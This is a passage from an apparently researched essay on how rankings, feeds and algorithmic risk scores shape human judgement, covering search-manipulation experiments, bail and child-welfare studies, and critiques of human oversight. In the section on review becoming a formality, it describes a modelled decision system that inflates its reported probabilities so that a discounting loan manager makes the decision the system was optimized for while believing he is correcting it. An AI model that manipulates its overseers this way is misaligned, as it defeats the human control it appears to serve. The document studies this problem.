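Few people seemed to notice the bias. In India, 99.5% showed no awareness of it. But people counted as aware only if they reported that something about the rankings bothered them and then described the bias in their own words, a test that would have missed anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it. In the American experiment, the 120 people who counted as aware shifted slightly more than the others, by 45.0% compared with 36.3%. The margins of error overlap, so noticing the bias may not have made people more vulnerable to it, but there is no sign that it protected them.

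### Replications and a test of order alone

Much of the later evidence comes from Epstein's own group. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the finding with 3,600 people in 39 countries and tested ways of weakening the effect. An earlier conference abstract, *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016), reported that warnings about bias reduced the effect and that only alternating the results between candidates removed it.

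Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than candidates. They recruited 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. In each experiment, all groups had access to the same web pages, and only the order differed. The number of people choosing the view favoured by the ranking rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. On artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, or about 13 percentage points. The first two experiments used data from 2016, when far fewer people would have had an opinion about AI than today.

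The order of videos may matter too. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, which again used an Australian election, ordering YouTube videos to favour one candidate raised that candidate's support by 51.5%. Repetition also seems to strengthen the effect. In an experiment in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, with 202 people in the biased groups, the increase went from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three.

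These experiments show what might happen if a search engine favoured a candidate, not that any real one does. They also leave open why the rankings influence people. When thirty web pages are ranked from most to least favourable to a candidate, a person who reads only the first page of results sees one side of the argument. She might be giving extra weight to whatever comes first, or she might be persuaded by the only arguments she has read.

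Draws and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited people with mild opinions on questions such as whether zoos should exist and gave each of them one page of ten search results, five on each side. The most biased condition put all the results for one side above all the results for the other, while the least biased mixed the two sides. Since everyone had both sides on the same page, any difference between conditions would have to come from the order.

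Draws and colleagues analysed answers from 364 people, 70% of whom changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the orderings of the search results. In a second statistical test, the data were about eight and a half times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. The researchers suggest that people adopt the view expressed in most of the pages they read. If so, the bias in Epstein's experiments would work mainly by keeping people from seeing one side.

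One reason for caution is that the main test measured how far people's opinions moved but not in which direction, so it could have missed an ordering that pulled opinions towards one side without making them move further. Another is that more than half of the participants answered the same question, whether obesity is a disease. The participants also looked unusually far down the list, so the result applies best to patient readers. An officer who opens only two results may see only one side of a page that is balanced overall.

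### What Google users see and what they open

A mock search engine lets researchers control the ranking, but it doesn't show what people come across in ordinary life. Robertson, who had worked on the 2015 experiments, measured this directly with Green and other colleagues in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). They asked people to install a browser extension during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. It saved the Google results that appeared on their screens, and the researchers compared these with the results people opened and with all the sites they visited. According to Northeastern University, the version published in *Nature* in 2023 used search results from 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

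Researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). In 2018, the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat was 0.062 for the results Google showed them, 0.106 for the results they opened and 0.206 for all their browsing. In 2020, the figures were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. Both groups therefore saw much the same sources on Google but differed more in what they chose to read.

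This is good evidence against a filter bubble on Google, in which software would show people mostly what agrees with their existing views. The small differences in what people saw came largely from their age, other characteristics and the words they typed. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices did more than Google's ranking to lead them to partisan or unreliable news.

But a search engine could influence everyone in the same direction without creating any gap between the parties. If Google had left out the same local newspaper for all users, the gap would be zero, though nobody would have read the newspaper. The study compares users with each other but doesn't compare their results with others Google could have shown. Algorithms can also influence browsing. Someone who opens a partisan site from a social media feed chose to click the link, but a recommender system may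 have put it there.

Epstein's and Robertson's findings are compatible. A strongly biased ranking can change the opinions of undecided people, but Google's rankings in these two elections varied little with the user's party.

### Answer boxes and AI-written summaries

Many search engines now show an answer above the links. Software usually fills the older answer box with a passage copied from one page, while a language model writes the newer kind of answer using several pages.

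A summary of this kind combines several of the effects, because the software selects which pages to draw on, orders the material and leaves most of it out. A list of links at least shows the titles of pages a reader doesn't open, but she can't tell from a summary what it omits from its sources. For our officer, a summary stating that the employer "has announced layoffs" could be accurate about every source it cites and still omit that the layoffs are in another country.

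The summary also changes how many people examine the links. If 40 of every 100 users stop after reading it and the rest behave as before, the top-ranked report of layoffs would get a click from 18% of users instead of 30%. The search engine would also have fewer clicks to learn from, and the absence of a click would not show whether a user found what she needed or accepted a wrong answer.

In one part of the experiment reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein's group compared 208 people who saw only biased search results with 213 who also saw an answer box. Those who saw the box opened 21% fewer results on average (3.35 compared with 4.25). Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

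The answer box reduced how much people read without clearly changing their opinions. One likely reason is that the results below it were already heavily biased, so the box could add little. The outcome might be different if the results were balanced and only the answer favored one side.

It is hard to say whether an AI-written summary would have a larger effect than the box. The summary can cover more of a question, which gives people less reason to read on, but it can also present both sides in a few lines, which an extract from one page rarely does. A fair summary might even improve on the ranking, because someone who would have opened only the first two links would learn that a third page disagreed with the first two.

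### Changing the order of a social media feed

Feeds are harder to study than search results because each user sees different posts and the platforms control the software. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. They wrote a browser extension that reorders a person's feed before it appears on the screen.

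The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For the first three days, the researchers left the feeds alone. For the next seven, a language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds, added extra ones to others' feeds, and let control groups keep their ordinary feeds.

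Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer flagged posts made people about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people whose feeds moved the flagged posts down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The researchers never deleted the posts, and anyone who scrolled far enough could still find them, but moving them down had almost the same effect as removing them. In short surveys inside the feed, these people rated themselves about five points less angry on a 100-point scale, though the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters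 of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point shift in feelings to about three years of change in American attitudes. That makes the shift sound substantial, but nobody knows how long it would last after the extension stopped. The estimate is also imprecise. In the earlier version, the gain in warmth was 2.11 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 4.06.

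That experiment shows what happens when someone reorders a feed for a particular purpose. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested the ordering that X itself used in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

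Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. On an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Switching did not measurably change people's party loyalty or their feelings towards the other party.

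Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of the opinions measured. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had similarly found that turning off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes. These results do not establish that the algorithm has no influence.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. In the chronological feeds these people would have had, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The algorithm had changed whom they chose to follow,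 so turning it off would not undo its influence.

This is the clearest evidence for the fifth effect, a change in what the user wants. It also describes a second kind of feedback loop, in which the lasting record is the user's own list of accounts, and retraining the model correctly would not remove it.

The explanation isn't certain. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select. These participants may differ from other users, for example in wanting more control over what they see, which could affect how they react to a new feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but say they can't rule out differences in personality. The results also come from one platform under one owner in 2023, and the opinions that changed were mostly those of Republicans and independents.

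The study by Piccardi and colleagues and the earlier research on Facebook and Instagram tested different changes, although Science Media Centre Spain (2025) describes the new findings as contradicting the earlier ones. A chronological feed can contain plenty of hostile posts, so replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one may not change people's feelings, even if removing the hostile posts would improve them. This may also explain why X's own algorithm had no measurable effect on feelings towards the other party.

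### From opinions to decisions

Most of these findings are about opinions. Epstein's experiments measured votes by asking participants a question, including in India, where nobody checked how they later voted. Draws and colleagues asked about attitudes, and Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings.

The findings about actual behaviour concern clicks, visits to websites and the accounts people follow. Little is at stake in these choices, and people can reverse them in a second. None of the experiments recorded a ballot, a purchase, a medical treatment or a loan. The closest is an experiment described by Gauthier and colleagues in which people stopped using Facebook during the 2020 election. It reduced reported votes for Trump, but the effect missed the standard of significance that the researchers had set in advance. It also removed a whole platform, which is a much bigger change than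 reordering a list.

The shift in average opinion isn't enough to calculate how many decisions a feed changed, because that number also depends on how many people were close to deciding differently. Suppose 100 people rate how much they prefer one product to another, from 0 to 100, and each buys it if the rating is above 50. If their ratings are spread evenly, a feed that raises every rating by two points changes about two purchases. If half the ratings are spread evenly between 45 and 55, there are five people for every point, and the same feed changes about ten purchases. If everyone is below 30 or above 70, it changes none.

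This is also why studies of undecided people produce large effects. Epstein and Li admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. Their percentages apply to such people and would be too high for the public as a whole, though undecided voters may settle a close election.

The experiments are also a poor guide to the size of an effect on real decisions because participants spend only a few minutes with one source of information and have nothing to lose by answering carelessly. A voter can draw on months of conversations and advertisements, and a patient choosing a treatment can ask a doctor. These other sources would usually weaken the influence of any one list, although repeated use could strengthen it, as in the experiment with three biased searches.

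Our loan officer is in some ways more like the participants in the experiments than like a voter. He knows almost nothing about the employer before he searches, reads for a few minutes, and decides right after. But he has the applicant's file, the bank's policy and a manager who may ask him to justify the refusal. The experiments make it plausible that the order of his search results affects some of his decisions, but they don't show how many.

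A bank could test how the order of search results affects its officers' decisions by giving them all the same 100 applications, with the report of layoffs ranked first for a random half of the officers and fifth for the rest. Suppose the first half refused an average of 60 applicants and the second half 50 (again, the figures are invented). The order of the results would then account for about ten refusals per officer, even though every officer could honestly say that he had made up his own mind.

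## How people decide when an algorithm gives them a score or recommendation

Our loan officer had already seen a score of 0.13 and the word "refuse" when he opened his search engine. Both are advice, because the score is a prediction and "refuse" is a recommendation, and the decision is still his. He defers to the advice if he follows it because it came from the system.

People can rely on an algorithm's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An officer with this bias might confirm the refusal even after reading in the file that the missed payment belongs to another customer. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that does better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm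 make mistakes tended to avoid it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The same officer can show both, by trusting the score for months and then ignoring it after one embarrassing mistake.

### How far advice moves people

Psychologists often measure how much advice influences a person's numerical estimate. The person first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate.

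weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer thinks 40 of every 100 businesses in a trade will fail within five years. A model predicts 60, and he revises his estimate to 55. He has moved 15 of the 20 points that separated him from the model, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, 1 means he adopted it, and a negative weight means he moved away from it. If his first estimate had also been 60, the weight would be undefined, because the formula divides by the gap between his first estimate and the model's.

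A high weight isn't a fault in itself. Let *h* be the typical size of the officer's errors and *m* the typical size of the model's. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

*h*² / (*h*² + *m*²).

An officer whose errors are typically twice as large as the model's should give the model a weight of 4/5, so the officer who moved from 40 to 55 moved about the right amount. If he and the model are equally accurate, he should have stopped at 50.

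The measure requires an initial estimate, which our loan officer never made because the score was already on the screen when he opened the case. The measure also doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions. For those, researchers can ask people for a first decision, then count how often they switch when the system disagrees, counting right and wrong advice separately. Someone who switches 80% of the time in both cases is deferring to the system without distinguishing good advice from bad.

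### Agreement without deference

Most offices record only the recommendation and the final decision, so their records don't show whether one influenced the other. If a bank's officers confirm the system's advice in 95 of 100 cases, they may be rubber-stamping it, or they might have reached the same decisions alone, since they and the model use much of the same information. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple decision trees that use only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge and a formula that relied on the same cues would often agree even if the judge had never heard of the formula.

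In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers measured how often a court official's decisions matched an algorithm's recommendations, both when the official was shown them and when the official was not. The official sees people soon after their arrest and either releases them on a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, or demands cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

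Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. If a number ended in an even digit, staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting details. If it ended in an odd digit, the judge got no printout, but staff calculated the assessment anyway, so the researchers know what it would have recommended. The table uses counts for 1,891 cases from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

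| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, assessment cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, assessment a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation (left-hand column) and three-quarters of the time with the printout (right-hand column). The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The right-hand column alone therefore doesn't show how often the judge followed the assessment, because much of the agreement occurred without it. Even two people deciding at random would agree in about 57% of these cases if one granted signature bonds as often as the judge did and the other as often as the assessment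 recommended them.

The increase could understate the effect of the advice if the judge moved towards the advice in some cases and away from it in others. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout affected who had to pay more than how many people had to.

Advice is likely to matter most when a person is undecided. PBS Wisconsin reported a hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official said it was a close call and that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He plainly deferred to the assessment, though he had heard both sides first.

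A stricter test changes only the score in a case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) uses this design in college admissions, varying which of two equally defensible algorithmic inputs a reviewer sees for the same application. A bank could do the same with the two equally accurate formulas that gave our applicant 0.13 and 0.09. If officers lent to her after seeing 0.09 and refused her after seeing 0.13, the choice of formula would have decided her case, even though a person made the final decision each time.

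### Whether risk scores improved judges' decisions

Whether the advice improved bail decisions is hard to measure, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this problem. A decision counts as a mistake if the judge grants a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or demands cash from someone who would have come anyway. *N* is the number of people, out of every 100 arrested, who would come to court on a signature bond.

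In Imai and colleagues' data, when the judge didn't see the assessment, about 23 of every 100 people got a signature bond and missed court, and 52 got one and came. If *N* of every 100 people would come to court when given a signature bond, the judge demanded cash needlessly from *N* − 52 of them, which makes 23 + (*N* − 52) = *N* − 29 mistakes in all. With the assessment, the figures were 23 and 51, which makes *N* − 28. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because cases were assigned more or less at random, so it drops out of the comparison. The judge made about one more mistake per 100 people with the assessment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

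In the published version of the analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following the assessment automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by requiring cash from more people who didn't need that incentive. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions less accurate.

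These analyses used early data. A summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The advice shifted decisions more for some groups than it did overall. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the official could see the assessment, compared with 58% when the official could not. But the share who committed a new crime was 28% with the assessment and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

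Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well, and the other is that bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the type of bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, better advice could hardly have reduced crime, however the official used it.

Judges in Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The scheme recommended alternatives to jail or prison for people who scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores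 influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scheme reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In a large Texas county, a risk-assessment policy reduced detention before trial, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

One reason for the result in Virginia is that the judges and the formula had different aims. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of new crime, so the formula gave young defendants high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the version published in 2024,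 Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following every recommendation would have put fewer people behind bars overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

These judges were partly deciding what a young person deserves, so an analyst who scored them only on predicting crime would count many of their overrides as errors. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a conflict between the people who introduce a system to achieve some goal and the people who use it to decide individual cases. Its experiment on a standard dataset suggests that reviewers can change the overall results significantly even if they are allowed to override only a limited share of the recommendations. The override rate can't show whether that is a safeguard or a failure, because the answer depends on whose goal is better.

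### Screeners who saw wrong scores

The best-known evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. A model gives the screener a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the family's administrative records.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how call screeners at a child welfare hotline used a model's risk scores. Because of a technical fault, the model sometimes used wrong inputs and displayed the wrong score. The study compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the model should have displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

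The fault created something close to an experiment, with real families and experienced staff. The screeners agreed with right and wrong scores at different rates, so they were not simply deferring to the tool, though they may still have missed some errors. They had heard what the caller said and could look at the family's records themselves, which gave them two ways to notice a problem.

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed the workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and White children referred for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced that gap to 9%. The workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's mistakes.

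A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, and Cheng and colleagues found that the effects on accuracy depended on how they measured it. Human discretion also does not always reduce racial gaps. In the Virginia courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most, Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities grew, partly because judges treated White defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

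More recent work on judges also suggests that what a reviewer knows matters. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The researchers used a model to predict the judges' decisions. When they added facts from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended, the model became more accurate for the better judges but less accurate for the others. The better judges may therefore have been using relevant facts that the others overlooked or misused, although the sample was small.

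### Hiring advice and answers from language models

These courts and the hotline used numerical risk scores from fairly simple models. A language model can give a recommendation in fluent sentences, and people can ask it about almost anything, including things they could work out for themselves.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased hiring advice changes whom people choose. They asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers matched the applicants' qualifications and used names and affiliations to suggest that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no racial group, participants chose applicants from each group at about the same rate. When the advice favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some participants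 followed biased advice even though they considered it poor or unimportant.

The researchers simulated the system, which let them control exactly how biased it was. The experiment shows how people respond to a given amount of bias, and their response to any particular product would depend on how biased it is. The participants also had no stake in whom the imaginary company hired.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions that made it answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

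In the first of three experiments by Shaw and Nave, people were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI assistant was right, compared with having no assistant, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. In a later experiment, they paid people for right answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. This improved performance, but a wrong answer from the AI still made people less accurate.

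These results closely fit the definition of automation bias, because the question contained everything needed to find the error. Following the AI could still be sensible for someone who expected it to be almost always right and didn't want to spend a minute checking. It would be a worse policy for a judge, who has more at stake than a participant in an experiment and has a duty to consider the case.

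A child-welfare screener who had just heard a caller describe a serious injury had a reason to doubt a low score before doing any extra work. A participant with a word problem, however, had to solve it independently to discover that the AI was wrong, and the AI had seemed to make that work unnecessary. In the hiring experiment, the applicants were equally qualified, so no single recommendation need have looked wrong. The bias would have been obvious only to someone who compared many recommendations. An officer reviewing one file at a time could not do that, but a manager could do it for a whole department.

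### Apparent and actual involvement

An applicant usually can't see how closely anyone checked a recommendation. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a person can meaningfully influence the case and whether a person appears to, which gives four combinations.

| | A person can influence the case | No person can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor uses medical images to help make a diagnosis | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk at a vehicle-registration office delivers a refusal but has no authority to make an exception |
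| No person appears to be involved | *Faux automation*: a delivery robot seems to find its own way while workers in another country send it directions every few seconds | *Full automation*: a machine draws the winners of a lottery |

"Skeuomorphic" is a design term for a feature that survives from an older version of an object, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. The clerk in the table has a similar role. Someone whose insurance card is in the wrong format might plead with her, because people can usually make exceptions, and learn only later that she never had that power. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worry that such appearances lead people to expect more chances for intervention than the system offers.

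Faux automation causes a different problem. Amazon's customers thought its Alexa voice assistant was fully automated, but employees were listening to some recordings to improve it. People who think only a machine is present may reveal things they would not tell a stranger. The public may also overestimate how much software can do without human help, and so misjudge whether to automate other tasks.

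The four-second loan officer doesn't fit neatly into any cell. He has the authority to lend, which the clerk lacks, but his click affects the outcome no more than her apology does. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out degrees of involvement.

### How review becomes a formality

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the officer's situation quasi-automation, meaning a process that is automated in every respect except that a person rubber-stamps the result. Wagner proposes examining seven things: how much time reviewers have, how qualified they are, how much liability they carry, what support they get, whether they must adapt to the system or it adapts to them, whether they have the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change decisions and regularly use it. Data protection law has its own tests for whether a review counts.

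People may have too little time to assess or correct an automated system. Wagner cites a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and argues that they are unlikely to get much longer to check a computer's assessment of the traveller. People in partly self-driving cars need about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so a driver who is legally in charge may be unable to prevent a crash that is five seconds away.

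Workload affects how much time people have for each case and how they divide their attention. A content moderator who judges thousands of images a day can give each one only a few seconds. Having too little to do can be just as bad. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. If a credit model is clearly wrong in 1 of every 200 cases and an officer reviews 40 a day, he will see a clear error about once a week. Each uneventful day gives him more reason to turn his attention to something else, so a more reliable system can receive less careful checking.

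More time won't help much if the reviewer lacks information. Suppose a loan officer sees only the score and a summary of the file the model used. He can repeat the model's work, less precisely, but he can't discover that a missed payment belongs to someone else without the original payment record or a conversation with the applicant. The screeners in Allegheny County had both a conversation and the records.

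Wagner's last criterion is harder to apply. He argues that reviewers who very rarely disagree with the machine probably have too little agency. But as the Dane County trial shows, agreement can have other causes, and a careful reviewer with an excellent model would rarely have reason to disagree. His evidence that police officers follow nearly every lead from a passenger-screening system is also fairly weak because it comes from conversations with people who know the field. A bank could learn more by adding 20 files with deliberately wrong recommendations to its officers' queue and counting how many they caught. It could also use entropy to measure how uncertain the outcome remains once the recommendation is known.

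Even a reviewer who regularly changes the system's numbers may have less influence than he thinks. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, imagine a loan manager who underestimates high chances of repayment. When the system reports a chance of 0.80, he decides as if it were 0.67. A system that has learned this pattern can report 0.94 instead, which he will treat as 0.80. He still believes he is correcting the system, but he makes the decision it was optimized to produce.

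This mathematical result describes an ideal case, in which the manager has no information that the system lacks and always discounts in the same way. If he realises what the system is doing and adjusts his response, it can no longer control him so precisely. In Xu and Dean's model, it can then convey only a range that contains the right answer. Real officers are less predictable than the formula assumes, but a bank that records every score and response already has the kind of data such a system would learn from.

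### Who takes the blame

Reviewers may also defer to the algorithm because overriding it is personally risky. If our loan officer lends against its advice and the borrower defaults, his manager can find the override in the log. But if he follows its advice and refuses someone who would have repaid, probably nobody will find out.

Suppose that an override which turns out well earns him 1 point of credit with his manager and one that ends in default costs him 20. If he puts the probability of default at *p*, he benefits from overriding a refusal only when

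1 − *p* > 20*p*

which means that *p* must be below 1/21, or about 0.048. The bank wants to lend to anyone below 0.10. If the officer realises that the missed payment isn't our applicant's, he will put her probability of default at about 0.06. The bank would want him to lend to her, but his own interests favour the refusal.

Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A risk score can change this by giving the judge a way to defend the decision. Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders, under rules that allowed longer sentences for high scores but no reductions for low ones. Sentences nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, only as a hypothesis, that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

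Blame can also fall on a reviewer who had no real chance to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand in that situation, responded wrongly. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' errors more than the automated system that had left them unprepared.

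Operators can still be at fault on Elish's account, which concerns a mismatch between how much control people have and how much blame they get. Wagner finds the same mismatch at borders, where police officers are personally liable for wrongful searches but the developers of the software that suggested them are not. He prefers the approach of European aviation rules, which protect front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience but still punish gross negligence.

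Naming the loan officer as the person responsible for each decision could therefore make the bank's process worse. If he is liable and has only four seconds to decide, his safest course is to agree with the model. The bank would also have less reason to improve the model, because it would record every mistake as his.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use technology, argues that these problems justify changing policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms.

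1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the assumption that human reviewers will catch the mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do this.
3. So the policies offer little protection, and they make faulty algorithms look acceptable by creating a false sense of security.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in a decision would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead.

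*Man and machine* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who didn't, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithms. The combination did best in only 16 of them. The paper also cites a later analysis of many studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks.

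These comparisons set a high standard, because a person with an algorithm can do much better than the person alone and still do worse than the algorithm alone. If the law or the public requires a person to decide, the relevant question may be whether the advice improves that person's decisions. Reviewers may also prevent some especially serious mistakes even when the combination falls short of the standard on average.

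The studies from Allegheny County show that some reviewers can notice wrong scores and reduce a racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. They don't show that reviewers in general can do this, so they count against a stronger claim than the one Green needs. Green could accept them as the kind of evidence that an agency should have to produce about its own staff. But these studies and the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the assessment, do mean that removing the human reviewer would sometimes make decisions worse.

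McLaughlin and Spiess show that the design of the advice also matters. They asked people to make 25 decisions in an imaginary hiring task, with recommendations from different algorithms. One kind of algorithm recommended the option it would have selected on its own. The most successful kind was designed on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, mainly when they are unsure, and was meant to help in those cases. People who used it did better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm alone.

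Suppose that people confidently decide 80 of 100 cases correctly and guess at the other 20, getting 10 of those right, for a total of 90. An algorithm gets 92 right overall, including 17 of the 20 hard cases. If people follow it only in the hard cases, they get 97 right, compared with 92 if they follow it in every case. Good results therefore depend on people knowing when they are unsure, but participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments often became more confident when they had less reason to be.

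An online hiring game is a weak basis for predicting how people decide in a busy office, where they have more experience but also more cases and more fear of blame. An agency that wanted to meet Green's standard would have to compare its own staff's decisions on real cases with and without the advice. Dane County did this before deciding whether to keep its assessment, and found that the advice changed some decisions without measurably improving outcomes.

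## When influence on a person's judgement amounts to replacing it

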